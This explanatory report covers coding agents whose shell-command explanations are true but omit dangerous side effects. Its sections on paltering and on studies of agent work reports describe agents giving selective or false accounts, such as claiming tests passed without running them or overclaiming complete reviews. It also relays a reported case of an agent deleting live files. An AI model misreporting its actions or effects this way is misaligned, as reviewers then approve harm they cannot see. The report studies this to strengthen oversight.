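# Command explanations that are true but leave out dangerous side effects

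## What a command explanation is, and how it can be true but incomplete

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project through a program that executes its requests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The commands are shell commands, which are lines of text such as `npm test` or `rm notes.txt` that the computer's command interpreter, the shell, carries out with the permissions of the person who started it. One command can delete a folder, upload a file or open a private directory to every account on the machine.

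Many coding agents therefore show an approval prompt before running a command. This dialog displays the proposed action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15 of them. The command often appears with a command explanation, a short natural-language description, written by a model, of what the command does. The reviewer, the person who reads the explanation, may know the shell well or hardly at all.

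An explanation can describe a command's main purpose correctly but omit that the command also wipes a database. This omission is harder to catch than a false statement, because a reviewer who checks every claim in the explanation finds no error.

### One command from proposal to execution

*Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" for the program that passes messages between the user, the model and the tools. The model does not run the tools itself. In the setup that Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes, the model replies with a structured message that names a command. The application runs that command in its own shell session and sends the output back to the model, which uses it to select the next step.

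Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing login test, and the model proposes `npm test`, the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests. Claude Code first checks the text of the command against the developer's permission rules, starting with those that forbid commands, then those that require asking the developer, then those that allow commands. Commands on a built-in read-only list, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally need no approval. For `npm test`, a prompt appears in Manual mode. Anthropic reproduces one in its permissions documentation. It has the title "Bash command", followed by the explanation "Run the test suite", the raw command, a notice that the command requires approval, and a question asking whether to proceed.

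If the developer answers yes, the shell receives only `npm test`, so the same tests would run whatever the explanation said. The developer also learns little from the raw command here, because `npm test` looks up another command in the project's configuration file and runs it.

The prompt also offers a "yes" option that stops Claude Code from asking again about any command that begins with `npm test`. Claude Code saves that answer as a rule for all later sessions in the same repository. The developer has then read only one explanation for all the commands the rule will allow, and the script behind them may change.

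Other products show the reviewer more or less information. In its notes on the May 2026 releases of the editor Visual Studio Code, GitHub (2026) lists an experimental feature that adds a risk level and a short safety explanation to terminal confirmations. A model generates both, so the risk level, like the explanation, is a model's opinion and not a measurement of what the command does. The editor Cursor shows less. Its dialog offers the choices Run once, Allow and Skip, and in the forum post *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user complained of approving "opaque one-liners" and asked for an explanation button. The user wanted an account of each flag, the order of operations and the agent's reason for the command, and listed highlighting of risky patterns, such as recursive deletion, as a "nice-to-have". This is only one user's request, but it reasonably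 suggests that people expect an explanation first of all to make the command understandable.

When the command has finished, the developer can read its output and, at the end of the job, the agent's work report, which is its own account of what it did. In some sessions, a person reads only these later texts. In September 2025, Willison described approving almost every command as the default in tools like Claude Code. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person. Here, "approver" means either the person or the model. When a person decides, Anthropic's security documentation makes that person responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval. The explanation is only an aid to reviewing the command itself.

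### False explanations and incomplete ones

Suppose a web project's folder holds three things outside version control: a `build` folder of compiled files, a `.env` file with passwords and access keys, and a small local database. All three are on the project's ignore list, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave alone. This is common practice because it keeps passwords out of the shared history. An agent proposes `git clean -fdx` and explains it as "Remove untracked build files".

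According to the Git manual, `git clean` deletes files that are not under version control, starting from the current directory. Without `-f` ("force"), Git deletes nothing unless someone has changed a configuration setting. The `-d` flag extends the deletion into untracked directories, and `-x` turns off the standard ignore rules, so Git deletes ignored files too. With these flags, the command deletes all three items, and no Git command can restore them because Git never stored copies.

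The explanation is still true. It follows the manual, which gives removing build products as an example of what `-x` is useful for. But `-x` removes every ignored file, not only the build products that people usually want to delete.

"List the untracked files that could be removed" would be a false explanation of the same command. It describes `git clean -n`, the dry run, which prints the candidates and deletes nothing, so a reviewer can refute it by looking up one flag. To fault the true explanation, the reviewer has to think of the `.env` file unprompted, know that it is in this folder, and know that `-x` makes the command delete it. Adding "only" would have made the fault easier to see, because "Remove only untracked build files" is false, and anyone can show this by comparing it with the command. Formal program specifications do this with a rule that nothing outside a stated list changes.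 Everyday explanations leave out the "only", but readers tend to assume it.

Securities fraud law makes the same distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court separated pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing and the silence has no particular meaning, from half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifying information. The Court compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert. The rule before the Court covers only half-truths, and the opinion quotes an earlier judgment that "literal accuracy is not enough". The explanation "Remove untracked build files" is like the child's statement about dessert, while a prompt that shows a command without an explanation is like his silence. The comparison is loose because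 the approval prompt also shows the raw command, so a reviewer who understands `-x` can see the missing fact. The Court expressly left open when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, so its opinion provides no test for applying the distinction.

### Three kinds of dangerous effect

In this report, a side effect is any change or data transfer that a command causes beyond the purpose stated in its explanation. Most side effects are trivial, such as a cache folder left by a test run or a log written by an installer. Dangerous side effects can be destructive, exfiltrating or permission-changing. A destructive effect deletes or overwrites data. An exfiltrating effect sends data off the machine or out of the organisation. A permission-changing effect alters which people or programs may read, write or run something. A true explanation can omit any of these effects, as these invented examples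 illustrate.

| Kind | Command | True explanation | Omitted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | `docker compose down -v` | "Stop the project's containers" | Deletes the storage volumes attached to the containers, often including a database |
| Exfiltrating | `git push --all` | "Push the bug fix to the server" | Uploads every other local branch too, finished or not |
| Permission-changing | `chmod -R 777 .` | "Make the deploy script executable" | Lets every account on the machine read, change and run everything in the folder |

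Willison names two of these kinds among the main risks of letting an agent run unattended: shell commands that delete or mangle things the user cares about, and attacks that steal source code or secrets. Changed permissions get less attention, perhaps because they do no harm until someone uses the access. Permissions also include more than file modes like those in the table. For example, Claude Code keeps its saved approvals in a settings file inside the project, so a command that edited that file could change what the agent may do without asking in later sessions.

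Exfiltration is also easy to overlook because a command can move data off the machine without naming an internet address. Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands includes `cat`, which prints a file. When an agent runs `cat .env`, nothing on the disk changes, but the program returns the file's contents to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers, so any passwords in it leave the machine. The label "read-only" correctly describes the command's effect on the disk but doesn't cover this transfer. A developer can add a rule that forbids the command or makes the program ask first. In a related case, described in the same GitHub release notes, passwords and verification codes that a user types at a terminal prompt go directly to the terminal and not to the model.

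Whether a prompt appears at all also depends on the kind of effect. In the preset that OpenAI's developer documentation calls Auto, Codex runs commands in the working directory without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. These rules are better at catching exfiltration than deletion inside the project. Codex also always asks before it uses a connected app's tool that is annotated as destructive. Shell commands have no such annotation, so the reviewer has to learn about their effects from the command text, the explanation or a separate check.

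### Precision and recall

Two measures borrowed from the evaluation of search engines assess truth and completeness separately. S is the set of effects that an explanation states, and A is the set of effects that the command actually has on a given machine. M is the set of material effects, the members of A that could change a reasonable reviewer's decision to approve, given the task and the machine. Vertical bars mean the number of items in a set, and ∩ means the items that two sets share.

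> Literal accuracy (precision) = |S ∩ A| / |S|
>
> Completeness (recall) = |S ∩ M| / |M|

Precision is the share of stated effects that occur. Recall is the share of material effects that the explanation states. In the `git clean` example, the explanation states one effect, the deletion of the build files, and that effect occurs, so precision is 1/1 = 1. The command has three material effects: it deletes the build files, the `.env` file and the database. The explanation states only the first, so recall is 1/3.

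Other explanations of the same command, on the same machine, score differently:

| Explanation of `git clean -fdx` | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove untracked build files" | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| "List the untracked files that could be removed" | 0/1 | 0/3 |
| "Delete the build folder, `.env` and the local database" | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| "Delete the build folder, `.env`, the local database and the system's log files" | 3/4 | 3/3 |

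The last row is the reason to report both precision and recall. A model could raise its recall by naming every effect it can think of, but each invented effect would lower its precision. Checking only for truth has the opposite weakness, because it gives the first row a perfect score.

Recall can also change when the command changes but the explanation doesn't. `git clean -fx build/` deletes files only in the build folder, since according to the Git manual only paths matching the given pattern are affected. "Remove untracked build files" is then a complete explanation, with a recall of 1/1. Git doesn't delete an untracked folder that is itself a Git repository unless the command contains a second `-f`. If the developer has such a repository in the project, perhaps with work that exists nowhere else, the second `f` in `git clean -ffdx` adds a fourth material effect, and recall drops to 1/4.

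### Why recall needs a list, and who can draw it up

A checker can compute precision by checking whether each claim in the explanation is true. Computing recall also requires a list of the command's material effects from another source, because the explanation may omit some of them. For `git clean`, a dry run with the same flags provides most of that list by printing what would be deleted. Few shell commands have such a convenient way to list their effects.

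The list also needs a sensible unit. Suppose the build folder contains 4,000 compiled files. Counted file by file, the explanation covers 4,000 of 4,002 deletions, a recall of 99.95 per cent, even though it omits the two files that matter. If each loss a reviewer would weigh separately (the folder, the keys, the database) counts once, recall is 1/3. General wording is also hard to score. "Remove all files that Git does not track" logically covers all three losses, but a reviewer who has forgotten that Git does not track `.env` won't learn from it that the file will be deleted. Scorers need to decide beforehand whether such a phrase counts as stating the effect.

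Recall also depends on which effects count as material, and inspecting the command can't settle that. On a developer's laptop, the database may hold two weeks of hand-typed test data, but in a disposable cloud environment, a script may have filled it a minute ago and can do so again. If `.env` there is also a copy of a file kept elsewhere, the build folder may be the only material loss, and the explanation's recall is 1. A strict reader might object that compiled files are never material, because the project can rebuild them. If they are excluded, the explanation states neither of the two remaining effects, so its recall is 0, compared with 1/3 when all three effects count.

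Whether a deletion would surprise the user depends on the task as much as on the machine. The Git manual gives a legitimate use for `git clean -x`, which is creating a "pristine" working directory to test a clean build. A developer who asked for that expects to lose more files than one who asked to free a little disk space, but may still not expect to lose the only copy of the access keys.

Wang and colleagues argue that whether it is safe to "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" depends on the structure of the user's project and the way the user works, which a list of forbidden operations cannot capture. Claude Code does not try to decide this case by rule either. In Manual mode, a `find` command that deletes every file ending in `.tmp` brings up a prompt each time, even if the developer has written a rule to allow it. Wang and colleagues conclude that such judgments need a person,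 because the relevant facts are often missing from the request and no model can supply them. Judging materiality does seem to need a person, but the claim that no model can supply the missing facts is too strong in general. An agent that lists the folder and opens the ignore file before proposing `git clean` can learn that `.env` exists and will be deleted, and say so. It may have no way to learn that the database took someone two weeks to fill. Recall compares the explanation's text with the command's effects, so an explanation that omits the database scores the same whether the model knew, could have known or had no way to know.

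## Why true explanations leave effects out

When a model explains `git clean -fdx` as "Remove untracked build files" without mentioning that it also deletes the `.env` file, its instructions may have covered only the command's purpose, it may never have listed the folder, or its training may have made it favor the reassuring part of the truth. The remedy depends on the cause, since a better instruction helps a model that already has the missing fact but not one that has no way to get it.

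### What the tools ask for

In Claude Code, the model writes the command and its explanation as two fields of one structured message. Anthropic's published type definition for developers makes `command` mandatory and `description` optional. It gives no length limit for the description and no guidance on what belongs in it. It also omits the instructions that Claude Code sends to the model with the tool, which may well be more specific.

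Anthropic's own examples of command descriptions are short labels. The sample approval prompt describes `npm test` as "Run the test suite". Anthropic's *hooks guide*, which explains how to log the commands the agent proposes, gives a sample entry that describes `ls` as "Lists files and directories". That is a complete account of `ls`, but nobody can tell whether "Run the test suite" is a complete account of `npm test` without looking up the script behind it.

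Anthropic uses a more demanding format for code review findings in the same developer reference. When Claude Code reports a problem, the model has to fill in a one-sentence `summary` and a `failure_scenario`, which describes the inputs and conditions that lead to the wrong output or crash. The shell tool has no comparable field for what a command will change or delete. Such a field wouldn't guarantee a correct answer, but the model would have to write something in it.

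Other agents give the model a little more direction. Opencode, another coding agent, requires a description. A code change that danielcherubini (2026) proposed for opencode contains its instruction for the field: "Clear, concise description of what this command does in 5-10 words." According to a linked bug report, every shell command failed when opencode required a description but did not tell the model that the field existed.

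Ten words are enough to cover every material effect in the `git clean` example. "Delete the build folder, `.env` and the local database" has nine, so the ten-word limit doesn't explain the omission. The limit matters for commands with many separate effects, and perhaps for effects that need a condition or a reason to make sense. For other commands, omissions depend on which facts the model chooses to include.

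Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, also has an optional description field. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* describes it as a "brief description shown to the user for confirmation". Another version of Google's documentation specifies a brief description of the command's purpose. Neither version sets a word limit. A model that explains `git clean -fdx` as "Clear the workspace for a fresh build" has given the purpose, as requested, but hasn't mentioned that the command deletes files.

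OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. When a command needs wider permissions, the model requests approval and explains why in one short sentence in a `justification` field. The instructions for this appear in a change to the Codex source code, *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*. They require the model to request approval immediately, without messaging the user first, if the sandbox has stopped an important command. The justification may then be the only new prose that the reviewer sees beside the command.

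The same instructions tell the model to request approval for commands that may destroy something, such as `rm` or `git reset`, unless the user clearly requested them. So the model has to recognise that a command may be destructive, but the sentence it then writes gives the reason for the request. "The failed merge left the project in a broken state" would be a good justification for `git reset --hard`, but it would not tell the reviewer that the command also discards all uncommitted changes to the files Git tracks.

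This difference between purpose and effect probably accounts for many true but incomplete explanations, although none of these documents measures how many. A command usually has one purpose, which the agent knows because it picked the command for that purpose. The command can also have many effects, most of which play no part in the agent's plan. A model that answers the question "what is this for?" well will tend to score high on precision and low on recall, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

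### Explanations requested separately

A tool can also request the explanation separately, after the model has proposed the command. *Shell Command Explanation Option* (Moon, 2025) added this feature to Codex in April 2025. A reviewer unsure about a command could select "Explain this command". Codex then sent the command to a model, displayed a detailed explanation, and let the reviewer approve or reject the command as before.

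Moon expected the feature to reduce the risk of approving harmful commands. In the manual tests he listed, he tried the feature on various commands and confirmed that the explanation appeared correctly and that the reviewer could still decide afterwards. He did not report checking whether the explanations were complete.

The same model ran the agent and explained its commands, which Moon presented as an advantage because the quality and style would be consistent. It is a drawback for catching omissions, because a model that gets the effect of `-x` wrong when it proposes `git clean -fdx` may well make the same mistake when it explains the command. A request for detail could still bring out facts that the model can supply but left out of a ten-word label.

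Reviewers also have to select "Explain" to see the longer explanation. Those who already suspect the command will do so, but a short, true and harmless-sounding description gives others no reason to. So the reviewers who most need the longer explanation may be the least likely to request it.

*Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy* (Traut, 2025) removed that step for some commands. When the sandbox stopped a command and Codex needed the user's approval, Codex sent the command back to the model and requested a summary, a risk level (low, medium or high) and a risk category, such as "data deletion" or "data exfiltration". Of the fields described here, the risk category is the closest to a question about side effects. If the model did not respond within five seconds, the user saw the ordinary prompt.

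Traut had the model do this in a new conversation thread so that the earlier conversation would not influence the answer. An agent that has wrongly concluded that `.env` is an old copy may describe deleting it as tidying up, and a model in a new thread does not start with that mistake. But it may also lack information the agent found. An agent that listed the folder and saw `.env` can name the file, while a model given only the command can at best warn that ignored files often include passwords.

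Traut removed the feature on 10 December 2025, less than seven weeks after adding it, according to the project's *Commit graph*, a dated list of code changes. In his note on the change, *Removed experimental "command risk assessment" feature*, he gives "lukewarm reception" in internal testing as the reason. He doesn't explain why the reception was lukewarm. Testers may have found the summaries wrong, slow or unnecessary, so the removal is not evidence about how complete the summaries were.

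In the Cursor forum thread *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff acknowledged a similar gap. The approval card showed why Cursor had paused, but not what the command did. The reply suggested pasting the command into a separate chat for an explanation. That chat would receive the command without the files around it, so it could explain the flags but would have to guess at everything else. How much this matters depends on whether the effect comes from the command's text or from those files.

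### Effects in the command text

Suppose a developer named Maria uses Docker, which runs programs in isolated environments called containers. She is tired of typing `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, before every Docker command. Her agent proposes `sudo usermod -aG docker maria` with the explanation "Let Maria run Docker without sudo".

This is true, and it is why people run the command. But in a standard installation, Docker's background service runs as root, the account that can read and change everything on the machine, and members of the `docker` group can send commands to that service. Maria, or any program running under her account, including the coding agent, can start a container with the machine's whole disk attached and edit any file on it as root. In practice, the command has given all of them administrator rights without a password.

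A careful writer who sees only the command could have mentioned this effect, because the command names `docker` and Docker's documentation warns that the group gives root-level privileges. If the explanation leaves this out, the writer either did not know it or did not think it belonged in an answer about the command's purpose. Better instructions could help with the second problem.

An option can change what a program does, so knowing the program's usual behavior is not always enough to explain a command. Anthropic notes in its permissions documentation that the `-c` option makes Git run a program named by the caller. A command that starts like a harmless request for the project's history can therefore launch another program. The option is visible in the command, but whoever writes the explanation has to read past the familiar part to notice it.

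### Effects in code that the command runs

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which reading the whole command does not reveal its effects. A user asks an agent to remove build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` runs commands listed under named targets in a file called the Makefile. In one project, the `clean` target deletes the folder `build/`. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's history.

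"Remove the build files and recompile" would be a true explanation in the harmless project but not in the other, where the clean target deletes the sources before the build starts. "Run the project's clean target, then start a build" is true in both because it describes the request to `make`, not the result. A model that tries to avoid false statements may favor such wording, which is less likely to be wrong but gives the reviewer less information.

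A writer who sees only the command cannot know which of the two Makefiles it will use. An agent working in the project usually can, because it can open the Makefile before proposing the command. It can also run `make -n clean`, which prints the commands that the target would run, in most cases without running them. When these checks are available, the explanation omits the side effect because the agent did not check.

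The code can be harder to inspect. To test systems that approve or refuse commands, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. They put the harmful code in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled binary. An agent can read a single script quickly, but it has to follow a chain from file to file, and it can't simply read a binary's machine instructions as text. The researchers hid the harm on purpose, but ordinary projects package their tools in the same four ways.

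Another recorded command, `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, appears to check the project's dependencies, the outside packages it relies on. When run in a sandbox, the script also read the protected `.env` file and tried to connect to three network addresses. The sandbox blocked the connections, and the script changed no files. The explanation "Check the project's dependencies" would state the apparent purpose but omit both actions. The recorded attempts alone don't show that the script would have sent the passwords anywhere, but a reviewer would surely want to know about those attempts.

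Sometimes a command runs extra code that it doesn't name. Git, for example, can run hooks, which are scripts that start automatically when certain events occur. Claude Code treats moving to another folder inside the project as read-only, along with many Git queries. But it asks for approval when one command changes folders and runs a Git query, because, according to Anthropic, running Git in the new folder can execute that folder's hooks. The explanation "Show the status of the other repository" could be true but leave out a script that the command also runs.

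This problem is largely specific to shell commands. Wu and colleagues point out that when an agent edits a file, the request contains the change. A request to run a shell command may contain only the name of a program.

A model that can't read the code could predict what it might do and warn about that. Wu and colleagues tested predictions with automated approvers, not with explanations for people. Predicted effects reduced harm but not false blocks (refusals of harmless commands), while observed effects reduced both. If explanations behave the same way, which would need testing, warnings based on predictions would mention more real dangers but would also worry reviewers about harmless commands.

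### Effects that depend on the machine

The same command and code can do different things on two machines. A widely reported case from September 2026 involved a Windows feature called a junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but points to another location on the computer. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked a Claude Code agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the original files alone.

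Ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test environment, a set of copied files containing 614 junctions that pointed back to the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned out the old environment, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes. The agent was supposed to delete around 7,300 of those, but 48,218 came from the live project. The deletion also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git database, so Git could no longer restore thousands of files whose names it could still list.

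The evidence for this account is weak because it comes from a since-deleted Reddit post, which TechRadar relayed without reporting any independent examination of the machine. The article also does not reproduce an approval prompt or an explanation that the developer read beforehand, so the case does not document someone approving a true but incomplete explanation. If the post was accurate, the case does show how much the effect of a deletion can depend on what the folders really are.

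An explanation such as "Delete the old test environment" would have been true, because the command did delete it. But a careful writer who saw only the command could not have known that the folder contained junctions, or where they pointed. An agent on the machine could have checked for junctions before deleting anything, because the Windows `dir` command labels them in its listing. It would also have needed to know how its deletion method treats junctions, since some methods remove only the junction and others also delete the contents of the folder it points to.

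Machine state is harder to deal with than a Makefile because the agent needs a specific question to ask. The command `make clean` includes the name of a target the writer can look up, but a command to delete a folder doesn't show that junctions might matter. The agent has to think of that possibility first, and there are many others, such as a disk shared with colleagues, a folder in use by another program, or a database with no backup.

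File names can change what a program receives. In a shell command, an unquoted `*` is a pattern, and the shell replaces it with matching file names before it starts the program. Anthropic warns that such a pattern could expand to an option like `-delete`. If a folder contains a file with that name, `find` may treat the name as an instruction to delete. Claude Code's Manual mode therefore asks for approval when an unquoted pattern appears with `find`, even if the rest of the command only reads files. This is probably rare in ordinary projects, but the command a model wrote and explained may differ from what the program receives.

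Even a careful check of the machine can go out of date. If an agent lists a folder, writes an explanation that is complete at the time, and then waits an hour for approval, someone may have added files in the meantime that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Effects beyond the machine

The command `npm publish` gathers files from a JavaScript project's folder and uploads them to a registry, from which other people can install them. "Publish version 2.1.0 of the package" is a true explanation of the command, but it leaves out which files npm uploads, and the side effect may come from those files.

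If the project doesn't specify which files to publish, npm normally leaves out whatever is on Git's ignore list. But if the folder also contains an `.npmignore` file, npm follows that instead. Suppose a developer created `.npmignore` to keep large test images out of the package and did not copy the line for `.env` into it. Git still ignores `.env`, so everything looks fine, but `npm publish` uploads it.

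Even a careful writer can't tell from the command alone which files `npm publish` will upload. An agent with access to the project can run `npm publish --dry-run`, which lists the files without uploading them. After a real upload, other people's programs may copy the package within minutes, and withdrawing it from the registry doesn't delete those copies. Nobody can list in advance who will download the passwords, but a writer can state that the command will make them public, which should be enough for a reviewer to refuse.

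Sometimes a command shows the destination but not what the computer sends there. On Windows, a path that begins with two backslashes and a server's name refers to a file on another computer. According to Anthropic, opening such a path can send the user's Windows credentials to that computer, so Claude Code asks for approval even if the command only reads. The explanation "Read the shared settings file" would describe the command's purpose but omit that credentials might be sent. A writer who knows Windows well could identify this risk from the command alone, but couldn't tell from it who controls the server.

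A command's destination can also be missing from both the command and the machine it runs on. `curl`, a common program for transferring data over the internet, follows redirects from one address to another when run with the `-L` option. Anthropic uses a short web address that forwards to GitHub to show why rules based on the visible address are fragile. An explanation based on that address has the same weakness, because the owner of the short address chooses where it leads and can change it after the model has written the explanation.

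In these examples, a writer who sees only the command could have stated the Docker group's privileges and the possible transfer of Windows credentials. For the Makefile, the junctions and the published files, the writer needed access to the project or the machine. The redirect and the later spread of the passwords depended on other people. So a model can follow an instruction to "mention all dangerous effects" for some commands but not for others, unless it may also answer that it has not checked or cannot know.

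### Whether training favours selective truth

The omissions discussed so far come from incomplete instructions and missing information. More troublingly, a model might know about a dangerous effect and still leave it out because training has rewarded answers that sound helpful and reassuring. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, as when the child in the Supreme Court's comparison admits only to having had dessert.

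In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues (2025) treated paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as one of four forms of disregard for the truth, along with empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. They found that such text became more common after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering also increased some forms, notably empty rhetoric and paltering.

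The mechanism could apply to commands. A person who compares two explanations may prefer "Remove untracked build files" because it is short, clear and correct. If they never run the command, the loss of `.env` doesn't affect their judgment, and the model learns to write more explanations like it. This is a conjecture, because Anthropic and Google don't disclose in their documentation whether they train their models on ratings of the description field. If nobody rates these descriptions, their style may come from the wording of the instructions and from habits the model learned elsewhere.

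Liang and colleagues studied settings such as product recommendations and political questions. They did not compare explanations of shell commands with the commands' recorded effects, so their study can't settle the question. The model's incentive to leave something out also differs between these settings. Concealing a product's flaw may help a shopping assistant make a sale, while concealing a deletion may help a coding agent get approval to continue. That approval could be a comparable incentive if the agent's training rewards finished tasks, but the study did not test this.

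A charge of paltering also requires evidence that the model had information about the effect, either from the command text or from something the agent had already read. An agent that never opened the Makefile can't be selectively truthful about the commands in it. If an agent lists a folder, sees `.env`, and then describes `git clean -fdx` as removing build files, it didn't omit `.env` because it was unaware of the file. But the model may have failed to connect the file with the `-x` flag, or followed an instruction to give only the command's purpose.

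A fair test would rule out missing information and the wording of the instructions as causes of the omissions. Researchers could take versions of a model from before and after training on human feedback, show each the list of files that a command will delete, and ask explicitly for the effects that might change a reviewer's decision. If the later version left out more of the serious losses, that would support the view that this training favours explanations of commands that are true but selective.

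The junction case is a small piece of evidence in the other direction. According to TechRadar, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message, and wrote "I broke something". But it disclosed this after the files were already missing, when concealment would have been hard to maintain. A model might report such a loss and still have left the risk out of a description written beforehand, when mentioning it could have prevented approval.

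## How often coding agents leave things out

No published study appears to have measured how often coding agents omit a dangerous effect when they explain a command before running it. Such a study would have to compare each explanation with an independent list of the command's material effects. Researchers have instead studied texts that are easier to collect, mainly work reports, descriptions of code changes and descriptions of tools. Their results differ widely, partly because they count different things.

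### Work reports and the actions they mention

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while working with coding agents in their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single requests by the agent, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its work report and compared it with the log of tool calls.

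A language model first split each report into separate claims. If a claim named a file or a command, a rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A model, acting as a judge, handled most of the others. Each claim could match at most one action. The researchers then calculated the share of actions that no claim matched:

> Omission = 1 − (actions in the log that a claim matches) / (all actions in the log)

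Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, average omission was 0.906, meaning that a report referred to about 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

The method makes a high figure almost unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even a flawless four-claim report on a 59-action session would score 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The calculation counts "I updated all twelve test files" as covering one edit, although it tells a human reader about all twelve. It also checks only the last message, so it misses any actions the agent described in earlier replies.

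Most of the missing actions are probably harmless too. Many of an agent's calls just open files or run searches, and few developers want a list of every file the agent looked at. This omission score gives reading a file the same weight as deleting a database, while completeness, as defined earlier, counts only material effects.

The score can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent runs `git clean -fdx` and later reports that it "removed untracked build files". The claim matches the command, so the action counts as reported, even though the developer still doesn't know that the command deleted `.env`. We therefore can't work out how often agents omit effects from how often they omit actions, and an estimate made that way could be too high or too low.

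The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the agent's actions by type, using six types such as reading, writing and executing. They scored each reconstruction with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The length of the log also limits this score, since four correctly identified actions against a log of 59 would score only about 0.13. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the agent had executed something, not what the command had deleted.

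The more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Such a report might leave out an unplanned deletion, but the researchers compared only six broad types of action, so they can't tell whether any reports did.

### Irreversible commands and a judge that failed its check

Of the 355,942 tool calls, 1,148 (0.3 per cent) matched text patterns for irreversible commands, such as hard resets, recursive deletes and forced pushes, which can overwrite the history on a server. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not report how many of these commands the agents mentioned afterwards, which would have been the study's most useful figure for this topic. It can't be inferred from average omission, because 1,148 calls are so few that the average would hardly change whether the agents mentioned all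 of them or none.

The 0.3 per cent figure is also not the share of commands that are dangerous. The pattern matches some commands that are usually harmless, such as a recursive delete of a build folder, and misses some harmful ones, such as a `make clean` that deletes the source code.

The study also gives a reason for caution about automated measurement. Without seeing the model judge's verdicts, the researchers decided by hand whether anything in the log supported each of 99 claims it had assessed.

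| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand check: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand check: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge and the hand check agreed on 55 claims and disagreed on 44. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the judge erred in the agent's favor by accepting a claim that the hand check rejected. In one session, for example, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files and had not run any tests.

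Because of this failure, the researchers draw no conclusions from the judge's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims lacked support. They keep the omission figure, arguing that a lenient judge could only match too many actions, making omission look lower than it is. This slightly overstates the case, since seven errors went the other way. But the judge's quality matters less here than it might seem, because there are so few claims that omission would be high even if every match were correct.

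The sessions come from one public collection, SWE-chat, and 82.9 per cent of them used Claude Code. They show how short final messages are compared with the work behind them, but not how often an agent fails to mention damage.

### Unfinished reviews that look finished

To test whether a report hides something that matters, researchers need a task where they know in advance what the report should disclose. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built five such tasks in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In each, an agent had to review a folder of 100 to 519 files and write a short brief. One task was to decide whether to release a payments service, and another was to check 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers planted defects in the files. In the prompts, they also asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review, which directly invited it to mention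 any files it had skipped.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened if a single line found only in that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. This test was generous, but the agents still left at least one required file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent.

A model judge then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews. In 152 of them (19.6 per cent), the agent admitted that it had not covered everything. In 409 (52.8 per cent), it falsely claimed a complete review. In the remaining 213 (27.5 per cent), it neither claimed a complete review nor disclosed the gap. The researchers call the last two groups misleading. These groups made up between 59 and 96 per cent of incomplete runs, depending on the model.

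The undisclosed gaps resemble true but incomplete command explanations more closely than the false claims do, and models differed a great deal in which they produced:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap admitted | Gap undisclosed | False claim of full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
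| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

A perfect check for false statements would catch all 36 misleading reports from Claude Opus 5 but only 8 of the 62 from Grok-4.6, because the other 54 contain no false claim about coverage.

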